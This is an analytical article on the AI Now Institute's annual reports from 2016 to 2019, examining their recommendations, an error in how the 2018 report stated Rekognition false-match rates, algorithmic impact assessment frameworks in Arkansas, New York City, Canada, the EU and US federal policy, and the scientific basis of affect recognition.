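# The AI Now Institute's Reports from Its Years at New York University

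## The institute and its four annual reports, 2016 to 2019

The AI Now Institute is an American research organisation that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence. It examines what happens to patients, tenants, defendants, pupils and employees when software helps make decisions about them. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the institute, and New York University (NYU) housed it in its early years. It published a general report with recommendations each year from 2016 to 2019, along with narrower studies.

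The AI Now Institute began as a symposium that Crawford and Whittaker chaired on 7 July 2016 with two offices of the Obama White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Economic Council. According to the institute's page on the event, 100 experts attended a closed workshop on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, followed by a free public evening. The institute opened at NYU on 15 November 2017 with money from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, and others. It has since left the university and is now an independent nonprofit.

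Crawford kept her job at Microsoft Research, and Whittaker hers at Google, while they ran AI Now. The title pages of the 2017 and 2018 reports list both employers. The two were therefore making demands of large AI companies while working for two of them, which matters when judging their independence.

The reports repeatedly use the term "automated decision system", which means software or a statistical model, with the people and data around it, that makes or steers decisions about people. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. A nurse from the state's disability programme had assessed her and allotted 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 the assessor came back with a laptop, and a vendor's algorithm now calculated the hours. In *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, Whittaker (2019) told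 a committee of the US House of Representatives that an error in the Arkansas system had left many patients with far too little care. She said the harm might have continued unchecked if Legal Aid of Arkansas had not sued and eventually audited the software.

The Arkansas tool was also a black box system, meaning that its workings and test results were closed to the public and outside reviewers. Either complicated mathematics or a contract can close a system in this way. In the court cases that AI Now collected for a separate 2018 study, *Litigating Algorithms*, often no government employee could explain or correct a decision, and agreements with the vendor blocked most other ways of getting an explanation.

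### The four reports side by side

Crawford, Whittaker and others published the first report, which came directly from the symposium, in September 2016. *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) followed in October 2017. Whittaker and colleagues published the third report in December 2018, and *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) came out in December 2019. The two founders are authors of all four.

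| Report | Authorship | Material | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Crawford, Whittaker and others | Expert workshop | Recommendations paired with problems, including legal protection for researchers who test systems |
| 2017 | Four authors, two outside editors | Expert workshop, then recent scholarly literature | Ten: no black box systems in core public agencies; bias trials before release and monitoring after it |
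| 2018 | Ten authors | Academic research, court cases, press reports | Ten: stronger sector regulators; trade secrecy waivers; truth-in-advertising law for AI |
| 2019 | Sixteen authors | Case material on harms and on the campaigns against them | Twelve, among them a ban on affect recognition in important decisions |

The four reports are reviews, not experiments or surveys. Each gathers what others had found in the previous twelve months, sorts it by theme and draws demands from it. The 2017 report describes its source as the latest scholarly literature, while the 2018 report relies much more on newspapers. The 2018 report opens with a list of the year's incidents, from Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data to a voice recognition system in Britain that led to wrongful deportations. Of the sixteen endnotes supporting the list, fifteen cite press articles and one cites a Facebook announcement.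 There may have been nothing better to cite for events a few weeks old, but as a result the 2018 report is often only as reliable as one journalist's story.

In their 2016 demand about researchers, Crawford, Whittaker and their co-authors asked that two American laws not restrict research into AI accountability. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the federal anti-hacking law, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bars people from breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Someone who wants to know whether a website treats Black and white users differently may have to create false accounts, which breaks the site's terms and might expose the tester to prosecution. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was challenging the anti-hacking law in court on this ground. The request was modest because it did not oblige companies to do anything.

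The first recommendation of 2017 was bolder. It was that core public agencies, meaning those in charge of criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education, should stop using black box systems. Campolo and colleagues included software that agencies write themselves, along with vendors' products and pre-trained models that nobody has validated. They based the recommendation on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, since a person cannot contest a decision that no one can explain. But they added that "at a minimum" such systems should be open to public auditing, testing and review. An agency could meet this weaker requirement and keep using its systems.

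The first recommendation in the 2018 report is addressed to governments. Whittaker and colleagues wanted lawmakers to expand the powers of existing sector agencies to audit and monitor AI, rather than create a national AI safety body or a general certification scheme. They argued that health, education and welfare each have their own history, rules and hazards, and that a general body would struggle to know them all. Their models were the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

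This is in tension with the eighth recommendation on the same list, which calls for an account of the "full stack supply chain" of an AI system: its training data, its models, the interfaces through which one company rents software from another, and the labour and energy behind them. Those components do not belong to any one sector. A hospital and a police force may license the same vision model, and it is hard to see which agency would then inspect its supplier. Whittaker and colleagues made a good argument for expertise in the place where a system is used, but they offered less on who should oversee the supply chain behind it.

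The demand on trade secrecy was more concrete. Vendors that sell to government should waive the legal claims that let them withhold information about their products, and public buyers should insist on the waiver before signing. *Litigating Algorithms* had found that most judges already ranked constitutional rights above a vendor's secrets, but a court considers the question only after the harm, and only if the person harmed can find a lawyer and an expert witness. A waiver in the contract would let someone examine the product before any harm occurred.

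Whittaker and colleagues asked consumer protection agencies to apply truth-in-advertising laws to AI, where marketing claims went well beyond what the products could do. This needed no new statute, because the agencies already police false claims about ordinary products. The rest of the 2018 list covers strict limits on facial recognition, protection for whistleblowers and for employees who refuse certain projects, outside audits, money for litigation and community groups, wider university curricula, and a critique of how companies approach diversity.

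### From research agenda to regulation and bans

In most of its ten 2017 recommendations, the institute asked for more knowledge or better conduct, including trials before release, standards for tracking datasets, research on hiring software, and figures on who works in the field. It did not ask legislatures for new laws in any of them. Fourteen months later it called for national laws on facial recognition and new powers for regulators, and a year after that it called for a ban.

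The simplest argument for regulation came from the events of 2018. The AI Now Institute's *Let’s begin with better regulation, protecting workers, and applying “truth in advertising”* (2018), a post announcing that year's report, listed Facebook's role in Myanmar, Google's censored search engine for China and the unrest in Amazon's warehouses, and traced them all to a lack of accountability. Whittaker and colleagues also thought the alternatives to regulation had failed. Companies had answered criticism with ethical principles, but studies of such codes found little measurable effect on how programmers work unless something enforces them. Mathematical definitions of fairness had multiplied too, but a formula that equalises error rates between groups doesn't help anyone decide whether to build the system at all.

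A further reason, which matters more for the bans, is that a tool can do harm without being inaccurate. In her testimony Whittaker described the risk assessment tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used to advise officers whether to detain or release an immigrant. ICE had adjusted the tool several times to restrain overly punitive officers, but in 2017 it changed the tool to recommend only detention. That year ICE detained over 43,000 immigrants with no criminal history, more than three times as many as the year before. Whittaker attributed the increase to the change in the tool, but the new administration had changed detention policy at the same time, and the totals cannot separate the two effects. Her underlying point holds without the numbers, because the tool did what ICE wanted.

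Testing and repair can address a tool's errors, but if the complaint is that a powerful institution can use the tool against people who have no say, a more accurate version may be worse. Whittaker told the committee that 100% accuracy would not solve the problem with facial recognition. On this view, regulating quality is not enough, and for some uses the only option left is refusal. The authors had a second reason to object to affect recognition, technology that claims to read emotion or character from the face, because they held that the science behind it was unsound.

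The audience changed along with the demands. The institute addressed its 2018 recommendations to "governments, researchers, and industry practitioners". Crawford and colleagues wrote the 2019 report for policymakers, researchers and, in place of industry practitioners, advocates. Its summary opens with tenants, students and employees who wanted a halt to particular technologies.

### The Rekognition figures

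One passage in the 2018 report lets readers check how carefully the authors handled evidence in making these demands, because the original source is public and the arithmetic is short.

In 2018, police in Orlando and a sheriff's department in Washington County, Oregon, were using Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The ACLU tested the service that July, and one of the ACLU's attorneys described the test in Snow (2018), *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. The testers loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into Rekognition and searched them for the face of every sitting member of Congress, which cost $12.33 in total. Rekognition returned 28 matches, all of them wrong.

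Whittaker and colleagues reported the 28 false matches correctly, but added that the error rate was nearly 40% for non-white members and only 5% for white members, with an endnote to Snow's article. Snow had written that people of colour accounted for nearly 40% of the false matches while making up 20% of Congress. The 40% figure is therefore a share of the errors, whereas an error rate is the number of people in a group whom the system got wrong, divided by the number in the group.

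The true rates can be calculated from press figures of the time. Axios' *Facial recognition's racial bias problem* (2018) gives the number of members tested as 535. A fifth of them, or 107, were people of colour, and the other 428 were white. Nearly 40% of 28 is 11.

| Group | Members | False matches | Error rate | Rate in the 2018 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People of colour | about 107 | about 11 | about 10% | nearly 40% |
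| White members | about 428 | about 17 | about 4% | 5% |

The published rates could not have been right, because 40% of 107 is 43 people and there were only 28 false matches in total. The 5% may be the overall rate (28 out of 535 is 5.2%) under the wrong label, though that is a guess.

The correction shrinks the gap between non-white and white members from eightfold to about two and a half times. The system falsely matched one in ten non-white members, rather than the supposed two in five. Their rate was still higher than that of white members, and if false matches were unrelated to race, a result at least this lopsided would come up only once or twice in a hundred such tests. The ACLU's finding of a racial disparity therefore still holds, but it comes from one small test in which a single name more or less shifts the non-white rate by a percentage point.

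Neither set of rates describes what police would see in practice. Each search ran against 25,000 photographs, while Washington County's database held at least 300,000, and a larger pool gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. The results also depend on the confidence score that the operator requires before Rekognition reports a match. The testers kept the default setting. Amazon objected that police should set the threshold far higher, recommending 95% and later 99%. The ACLU replied that an independent expert had verified the test, and that Amazon's website showed a score of 80% for verifying users by face. In a timeline of the dispute, the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* added that Amazon and Washington County had published joint instructions for searching arrest photographs with a threshold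 of 85%. That is a strong answer on how people actually used the product, but it doesn't show how many of the 28 matches a threshold of 99% would have removed. Whittaker and colleagues quoted Amazon's admission that an unrepresentative database can skew results, but their account of the test leaves out the threshold dispute.

When Whittaker testified six months later she cited the 28 false matches and gave no rates for either group.

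### Research and advocacy in the same document

The slip would matter less in a neutral survey. By the time of the ACLU's test, AI Now had already joined the ACLU and more than 30 other organisations in calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to government agencies, and its error favoured that campaign. The error illustrates the general objection to the annual reports, which is that people who want an outcome will check a helpful number less carefully than an unhelpful one, and readers cannot tell from the page which numbers were checked carefully.

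Other passages raise the same worry. In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues declared the debate over whether AI systems cause harm and bias "settled", with evidence "beyond doubt". That is a strong claim to make about a whole technology from one year's cases. They devoted a chapter to the coalition between researchers and organisers, and praised the walkout of 20,000 Google workers that November. Whittaker later told Congress that she had "proudly organized with fellow tech workers at Google", but the text of the chapter does not mention her organising. The 2019 report opens with tenants who opposed facial recognition in housing. AI Now had itself written to a New York State agency that spring in support of Brooklyn tenants in such a dispute.

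The best reply comes from Whittaker's testimony. She argued that much of what the public knows about AI comes from the marketing departments of the companies that sell it, and that secrecy law keeps outsiders from testing the products. Under those conditions, a detached researcher has little to study. Legal Aid of Arkansas learned what was wrong with the home care algorithm by suing, and reporters learned about Google's military contract from employees. On this view, advocacy is how the evidence becomes public, and a researcher who declines to take part ends up relying on the vendor's account. AI Now was also open about its aims. It states in its reports that it works with affected communities to promote justice and equity, and it disclosed the letter to Amazon in the 2018 report.

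The reply justifies taking sides but doesn't excuse weak checking. A group with declared aims needs careful checking more than others do. The 2017 report credits two outside editors, Andrew Selbst of Yale and Solon Barocas of Cornell, but the 2018 title page credits none. An outside editor who checked the 2018 report against Snow's article would have caught the problem with the 40% figure in a few minutes.

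### Documented influence and parallels

In the rest of this report, "documented influence" means a change in policy with a record that connects it to AI Now, such as a citation, a consultation, testimony or an official's own account. A "parallel" is a later rule that resembles a recommendation but has no such record. The resemblance may have a common cause. Many groups were asking for audits of government algorithms in 2018, and a legislator who adopted the idea could have got it from any of them.

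Whittaker testified before the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 26 June 2019. She cited the annual reports and turned their demands into requests to Congress, making some of them stronger. The institute had written in 2018 that vendors "should" waive trade secrecy, and she asked lawmakers to require it. She also asked them to mandate Algorithmic Impact Assessments, public reviews of a system before its adoption, for private companies as well as agencies. Her appearance shows that the committee heard the institute's case, but evidence of an effect on policy would require the testimony to show up again in a bill, a committee report or a member's explanation of a vote. Whittaker told the committee that Canada had adopted the assessment framework. That would be a policy effect, but the Canadian government is a better source for it than her testimony.

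The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is a harder case. From 2021 to 2022, Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West served as senior advisers on AI to its chair, Lina Khan. All three had co-written the 2019 report, and Kak and West now run the institute. An appointment goes well beyond a hearing, since the head of the agency chose these people and paid for their advice. The appointments show that they had access to Khan, but not what they advised or what she did because of it.

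In September 2024 the Commission announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply, including one against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer". The cases are very close to what Whittaker and colleagues had asked of consumer protection agencies in 2018. The parallel is more suggestive than most, but no complaint citing the reports, or official crediting the advisers, has yet turned up to show that AI Now influenced the cases. The three advisers had left about two years earlier, and the Commission had good reason to act without the reports, since it had held power over deceptive practices since 1938 and exaggerated claims about AI were booming.

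## Algorithmic Impact Assessments for public agencies

Six months after calling on core public agencies to stop using black box systems, AI Now published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker, 2018). The report describes a public assessment that an agency carries out before it adopts an automated decision system and repeats while the system is in use.

The agency starts the process before committing to a system and follows four steps in a fixed order. First, it publishes its own definition of "automated decision system". It then discloses each system the definition covers, along with its purpose, reach, internal rules and timetable. Next, it assesses each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains how it will address them. Finally, it plans how outside researchers will get access once the system is running.

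The public can then comment on the whole document or on one part at a time. In the formal challenge period that follows, people can go to an oversight body or a court if the agency has left out a system that belongs on the list, accepted a vendor's overbroad secrecy claim or missed an important harm. The agency then renews the assessment on a schedule, for example every two years, though a short update is enough where little has changed.

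Most agencies could fit the assessment into their existing process for buying software, but they get some systems without buying them. The data analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council. Reisman and colleagues therefore proposed assessing every system, regardless of how the agency acquired it.

### What the framework borrows

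The main model for Algorithmic Impact Assessments is the environmental impact statement. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a US federal agency must study how a major project would affect the human environment before going ahead. Reisman and colleagues adopted the early timing, the involvement of outsiders, and the plain summary alongside the technical assessment. They conceded that such statements had not solved environmental degradation, but credited them with making agencies more sensitive to the environment. They also reported a failure in Corpus Christi, Texas, where a highway assessment did not foresee that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. The residents later won a multi-million-dollar settlement.

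An environmental impact statement requires an agency to examine harm, but US courts don't read the law as requiring it to choose the least harmful option. Under the AI Now framework, an agency also has to argue that its system will have a net positive effect on the communities concerned, and the public should be able to stop a system that fails to benefit them. Reisman and colleagues don't explain how a court would judge the net effect when some people gain from a system and others lose.

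"Algorithmic Impact Assessments: A Practical Framework for Public Agency Accountability" compares its proposal with the data protection impact assessment, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires for risky uses of personal data. The EU assessment covers companies as well as public bodies. But organisations need not publish it, and it gives outside researchers no access and individuals no way to contest a decision. Under the EU rules, an organisation deals mainly with its regulator, whereas the AI Now version involves the people the system will affect.

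### The Arkansas algorithm, step by step

Arkansas adopted its home care algorithm two years before the framework existed, so it is a fair test of what each step would have added. The software cut Tammy Dobbs's care from 56 hours a week to 32, or by 43%. The plaintiffs in a state lawsuit alleged an average cut of the same size, according to Justia's summary of the 2017 ruling in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. An assessor asked a long list of questions, and the algorithm used about 60 of the answers to sort each person into a category, for which the state had set a number of hours. For some people, a one-point difference on one answer changed their care by dozens of hours a month.

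Any reasonable definition of an automated decision system would have covered the Arkansas tool, but a department that counted only machine learning could have left it out, because the algorithm fits on about 20 printed pages and works much like a flowchart. Reisman and colleagues wanted definitions to cover the people and choices around the software too. In Arkansas, that would include the assessors, who sometimes scored the same person very differently, and the officials who set the hours.

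Beneficiaries found out about the new method when their hours fell. Kevin De Liban, their lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, learned only after suing that an algorithm was involved. A public notice would have told them about the algorithm before the cuts, but it would not have exposed the software's faults, because it would have described the algorithm the state thought it was using. The Markup (2020) reported that the vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes problems and that it had also miscoded cerebral palsy, Dobbs's condition.

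Self-assessment would have been the department's best chance to catch the tool's problems. It could have run existing beneficiaries' latest answers through the new tool and compared the results with their current hours. Large cuts for people with cerebral palsy would have stood out, and someone might have asked why. It is less clear that the department would have caught the diabetes problem, which reduced care for about 19% of beneficiaries. Brant Fries, who designed the underlying algorithm, did not consider it an error, and New York was using the same version. The state also believed that its nurses had been arbitrary or had favoured some people, so it might have taken large changes as proof that the tool was working. Assessing the software also could not have settled how much care Arkansas was willing to pay for.

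**Researcher access.** In court, De Liban asked Fries to work through the record of one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. A researcher with the same records could have found the mistake without a lawsuit. But Reisman and colleagues expected researchers to get access after a system launched, perhaps within six months, which is a long wait for someone who cannot get out of bed alone.

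**Public comment.** Arkansas beneficiaries knew things that the department did not. One assessor had recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. The state already had to give public notice of new rules, so the case offers some evidence of what comment can do. In May 2018 a judge found that the department had not given adequate notice of the algorithm (Associated Press, 2018). When the department later sought approval for new rules, two legislative committees listened to beneficiaries and recommended against the rules, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The department maintained that until they were approved it could not allot hours to new enrollees or reassess existing ones, a group of more than 4,000 people.

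At one point, nine of the 196 people who had appealed against their individual cuts had won. A challenge to the whole assessment would have let them attack the formula instead of arguing about a single score. But the court case suggests that an agency that only has to repair its procedure can usually do so and keep its system. The judge's objection in May 2018 was to the lack of notice, and within days the department issued an emergency rule that allowed the algorithm without any notice. He held the department in contempt, but the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed him by five votes to two, finding that the emergency rule had complied with his order, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The department then adopted a new rule and the lower court lifted its ban, so the justices dismissed the remaining appeal as moot in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

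The state eventually dropped the algorithm, but its replacement shows why an assessment has to be repeated. According to the lawyers' own account, *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, the system in use from 2019 was technically simpler and found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal, and a review of the old algorithm would have done little to help them. The state later settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to fix the appeals process.

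### Who defines, who checks and who pays

Each agency defines which systems it must assess, and it has an obvious reason to define them narrowly. Reisman and colleagues also saw a danger in a definition so broad that a civil servant's spell-checker would need an assessment. They warned against copying the EU's definition of profiling unchanged, because it concerns individuals and would miss software that predicts crime by neighbourhood. They proposed that every agency publish a definition at least once, even if it believes that it has no such systems, and that the public be able to contest omissions. Publication and public challenge are a sensible way to expose a bad definition, but they depend on someone outside the agency knowing that an omitted system exists.

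*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* allowed researchers to request a review before launch, during the comment period, if the agency's own assessment was inadequate or a particular risk remained. But the agency would still decide whether to delay its own project. A stronger rule would require outside testing before launch wherever a mistake could deprive people of care or liberty, and allow later access for other systems.

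AI Now was most concerned about who would pay for audits. It warned that outside auditing could become "an unfunded tax" on researchers and the communities they work with, while in-house auditors might become captive to the agencies they audit. It proposed an independent oversight office similar to an inspector general, money to pay external auditors, and community boards to review research proposals. All of these need a legislature to act, so an agency that adopts the framework voluntarily gets the researchers' labour without the funding to pay for it.

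Andrew Selbst had helped edit the 2017 report, and the framework cites his earlier proposal for policing. He returned to the subject in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), where he considered rules that would bind private developers. Only the developer knows enough to assess its own system, so a regulator must leave it some discretion, and the developer will use it to limit its liability and protect its profits. Selbst did not expect such assessments to prevent much harm at first, but he thought them worth having because even imperfect compliance leaves a record policymakers can learn from. An agency that buys from a vendor faces the same problem of relying on the developer. Arkansas officials could not have assessed the coding of cerebral palsy without the vendor's help.

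Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that people decide what counts as an "impact", and that organisations tend to prefer impacts they can quantify. A state could report the percentage by which average care hours fell, but that figure would not convey what it is like to wait eleven hours for an aide's next visit. They wanted affected people to help decide what the assessment measures so that it closely reflects the harm.

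*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins et al., 2021), written by many of the same researchers, draws on the history of impact assessments in other fields to argue that the form of accountability depends on choices such as who carries out the assessment, when, and what becomes public. Two governments can therefore both claim to require algorithmic impact assessments even though their requirements have very little in common, and this is roughly what happened.

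### New York City's task force

In August 2017, New York City Council member James Vacca introduced a bill to make city agencies publish the source code of their algorithms. After city officials raised concerns about feasibility and security, the council removed every disclosure requirement. In December 2017, it voted 47 to 0 for a law that only created a task force to make recommendations. AI Now had not yet published its framework, so the framework cannot have shaped the law.

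AI Now's Whittaker joined the task force in May 2018, after a coalition of advocates and researchers recommended her. The AI Now Institute (2019) also submitted written comments arguing, among other things, that vendors often claim secrecy without evidence that an inspection would harm them commercially.

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) failed at the first step of the framework, defining an automated decision system. Its members spent months on the definition and never agreed. The law's wording arguably included spreadsheets and internet searches. Some members wanted to keep the definition broad, while others thought this would make any rule unworkable. They settled for questions that would help agencies identify "highest-priority" systems. The members from outside government had asked to see which systems the city was using, but the task force reviewed four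 examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments.

The report's recommendations, all advisory, include parts of the framework in weaker forms. Agencies would assess important systems internally for disproportionate effects on protected groups. They would publish information where the law and security allowed, and invite comment where "operationally feasible". They could choose to bring in outside experts. Members disagreed about giving the proposed central office enforcement powers, so the report left them out.

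AI Now and its allies published their own account, *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), two weeks later. Although its subtitle calls it "A Shadow Report", they wrote it before the official report appeared and did not review that report. Richardson edited contributions from civil rights groups and researchers, and Whittaker endorsed the result. It gives one side of the dispute in detail. According to Richardson, the task force never announced its summer community meetings on its website, and its chairs cut short the public part of the first forum after people began asking questions. The official report describes the same period as a robust programme of public engagement.

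Richardson and her contributors cited the 2018 report and recommended an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before any purchase. Their definition was as broad as the law's, covering anything that aims to "automate, aid, or replace human decision-making". To avoid having to assess every spreadsheet, agencies could exclude trivial tools if they published the exclusions with reasons. The public could then challenge an exclusion. This is better than the 2018 version because it shows people what the agency has left out.

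Their numerical test for discrimination was less careful. An agency would have to publicly justify any system that affected a protected group at a rate that "varies by four-fifths or more". US employment regulators use a similar rule of thumb, under which a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's is a warning sign. If a system approved 50% of one group and 30% of another, the second rate would be 60% of the first, which fails the employment rule. Read literally, the shadow report's test would not require the agency to justify that system, since the rates differ by two-fifths. The contributors presumably meant the employment rule.

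The mayor responded to the task force with an executive order creating an Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. A City Hall spokesperson said the officer would carry the work forward, but Richardson called the post an effort "to seem like they did something", quoted in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). Whittaker told WNYC (2019) that the report could have been written without a task force. AI Now had documented access to the process, but by its own members' account it got little of what it wanted.

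### Canada's scoring rule

Canada went further and made assessments compulsory for federal departments. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the final results before it puts a system into production. It must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The directive uses the same definition for every department, which includes any system, tool or statistical model that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client (Government of Canada, 2025), so the Arkansas flowchart would probably have been covered.

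The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a scored online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about consultation and safeguards, worth up to 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points (62 of 77), the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score. The result places the system in one of four levels. Level I covers scores up to 25% of the maximum risk score, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV anything higher.

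Suppose two departments propose systems with the same risk score of 95, but one system has one more safeguard point than the other.

| Safeguard points | Share of 77 | Risk score after any deduction | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 79.2% | 95 | 56.2% | III |
| 62 | 80.5% | 80.75 | 47.8% | II |

One point moves the second system down a level, and the level determines what the department must do next. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps staff manage claims shows a risk score of 30. That score put the system at Level I, the lowest level, so the department did not have to arrange a peer review or notify clients.

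The weights support the concern of Metcalf and colleagues about measures that drift away from harm. Questions about the system's impact can contribute 52 points, less than a third of the total, while questions about its data can contribute 55. A department could also answer every question honestly and still have a vendor's coding error in its software, because the questionnaire covers the type of system and the precautions around it. Finding the error would depend on the testing and review that come with the higher levels.

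Canada's version kept self-assessment, publication and renewal but dropped the public comment period, the right to challenge a poor assessment and the plan for researcher access. Watkins and colleagues call the result a "checklist-style version". Publication has still proved useful. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, interviewed a Canadian immigration lawyer who reads the published assessments to work out how the immigration agency's systems affect his clients, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The Forum's report *AI Governance on the Ground* notes that the officials who run the tool call it a work in progress. They have revised both the questions and the scoring, which had a maximum risk score of 126 in an older version.

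Apart from Whittaker's testimony, the evidence that Canada took the idea from AI Now is circumstantial. The two proposals share a name, and *The Government of Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment* set out the Canadian one later in 2018, after AI Now's.

### The European Union and US federal agencies

Article 27 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, requires public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. A July 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, and those for the uses that Article 27 covers now begin on 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

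Article 27 requires the organisation to describe how it will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The organisation then notifies a regulator of the results. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. The Act does not require a comment period or give independent researchers access. It might not cover the Arkansas tool at all, although it lists eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use. The Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and lawyers could argue about whether that exclusion applies to a scoring flowchart.

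The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025, replacing the Biden administration's rules for federal agencies. It requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data, likely effects and reassessment schedule. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it, whereas AI Now had wanted a reviewer from outside the agency. Agencies also have to monitor the system and offer people a way to appeal. They publish an inventory of their AI uses but don't have to publish the assessments, and a senior official can waive the requirements.

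No known record ties either the EU article or the US memorandum to the 2018 report, so both count as parallels. The memorandum would not have helped Tammy Dobbs, because it binds only federal agencies and a state agency ran her programme.

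## The call to ban affect recognition

Affect recognition is meant to infer what a person in a picture feels or is like, whereas facial recognition is meant to identify the person. By 2019 employers were using affect recognition to judge applicants in video interviews, schools to measure pupils' engagement, and shops to choose which advertisement to show, according to Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by large technology companies.

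### From a face to an emotion label

The software finds the face in an image and then measures what the face is doing. Some systems use the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It assigns a number to each visible muscle movement, such as 4 for a lowered brow and 12 for a raised lip corner. The software then converts the movements into a score for each emotion on a list. A lowered brow with raised upper eyelids and tightened lips would count towards anger. Other systems are instead trained on photographs that people have labelled "angry" or "happy", and predict which label a new face would get.

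According to *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response*, a review of consumer research, the coding system describes only facial movements, and anyone who wants to infer an emotion from them needs a separate guide to interpretation.

Ekman's theory supplied that interpretation. He argued from cross-cultural research that people everywhere recognise the expressions of certain "basic" emotions, which *From seeing to showing* lists as happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. In one study, Ekman read short stories to Fore people in Papua New Guinea and asked them to show the face they would make. He then played videotapes of nine of them to 34 American students, who had to pick one of six emotions. The students chose the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 51% for anger and 18% for fear, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.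 The theory suits software developers well because it gives them a short list of categories and a typical face for each.

### From "stringent regulation" to a ban

In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues called for "stringent regulation" of both facial and affect recognition in a single recommendation. They wanted national laws with strong oversight and clear limits, and the right for communities to reject the technology. They worried most about its use in hiring, insurance, education and policing. One example was the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, which had looked at a webcam system that would show a teacher the mood of the class. They found no evidence that anyone had told the students.

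A year later, the 2019 report's first recommendation was that regulators ban affect recognition in important decisions, such as those about who gets a job or an interview, what insurance costs, how much pain a patient is in and how well a pupil is doing. The report also asked companies to stop deploying it in the meantime. For facial recognition, it asked only for a halt in sensitive settings until researchers had studied the risks and governments had adequate rules. The difference makes sense if the science is the problem, since a regulator can't set safe conditions for using a tool that doesn't measure what it is supposed to. Reuters' *Researchers criticise AI software that predicts emotions* reported that AI Now also thought there was still time to stop affect recognition from spreading.

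The reports are inconsistent about how bad the science was, and their milder descriptions fit the research better. The 2018 summary calls affect recognition "debunked pseudoscience", but the recommendation a few pages earlier says only that its claims lack robust evidence. The 2019 recommendation refers to "contested scientific foundations", while the summary says there is "no sound scientific basis".

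The reports also conflate three objections that need different evidence. The first is that a face does not reveal an inner state reliably enough to justify a decision. The second is that the software's mistakes harm some groups more than others, especially Black people. The third is that employers and governments should not read people's inner states, even if they can do so accurately.

### What a scowl reveals

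The main evidence on validity is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review by five researchers. They asked whether the six emotions have distinctive expressions that are reliable enough to show what someone feels. They named some of their own earlier articles among those that had encouraged belief in such expressions.

Their two most relevant tests are reliability, which is how often people make the expected face when they feel an emotion, and specificity, which is how rarely they make it when they don't feel that emotion. On reliability, they drew on a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Under the standard the reviewers adopted, 20% to 39% is weak support and anything lower is no support. In a study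 of judo fighters outside the laboratory, only 8 of 55 winners produced the smile that supposedly marks real happiness, and all eight were interacting with other people at the time.

Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies never reported how often people made the facial expression without feeling the emotion. This is a serious gap, since the software has to infer the emotion from the expression.

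For example, suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are angry. Barrett told The Times (2019), in *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions*, that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry, so 25 of the angry people would scowl. If 5% of the other 900 also scowl, perhaps because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes, that adds another 45 people. Only 25 of the 70 people scowling would be angry, so a scowl would mean anger about 36% of the time.

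The 25% comes from research, but the other two inputs are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Assumed share who are angry | Assumed share of others who scowl | Chance that a scowl means anger |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 74% |
| 10% | 5% | 36% |
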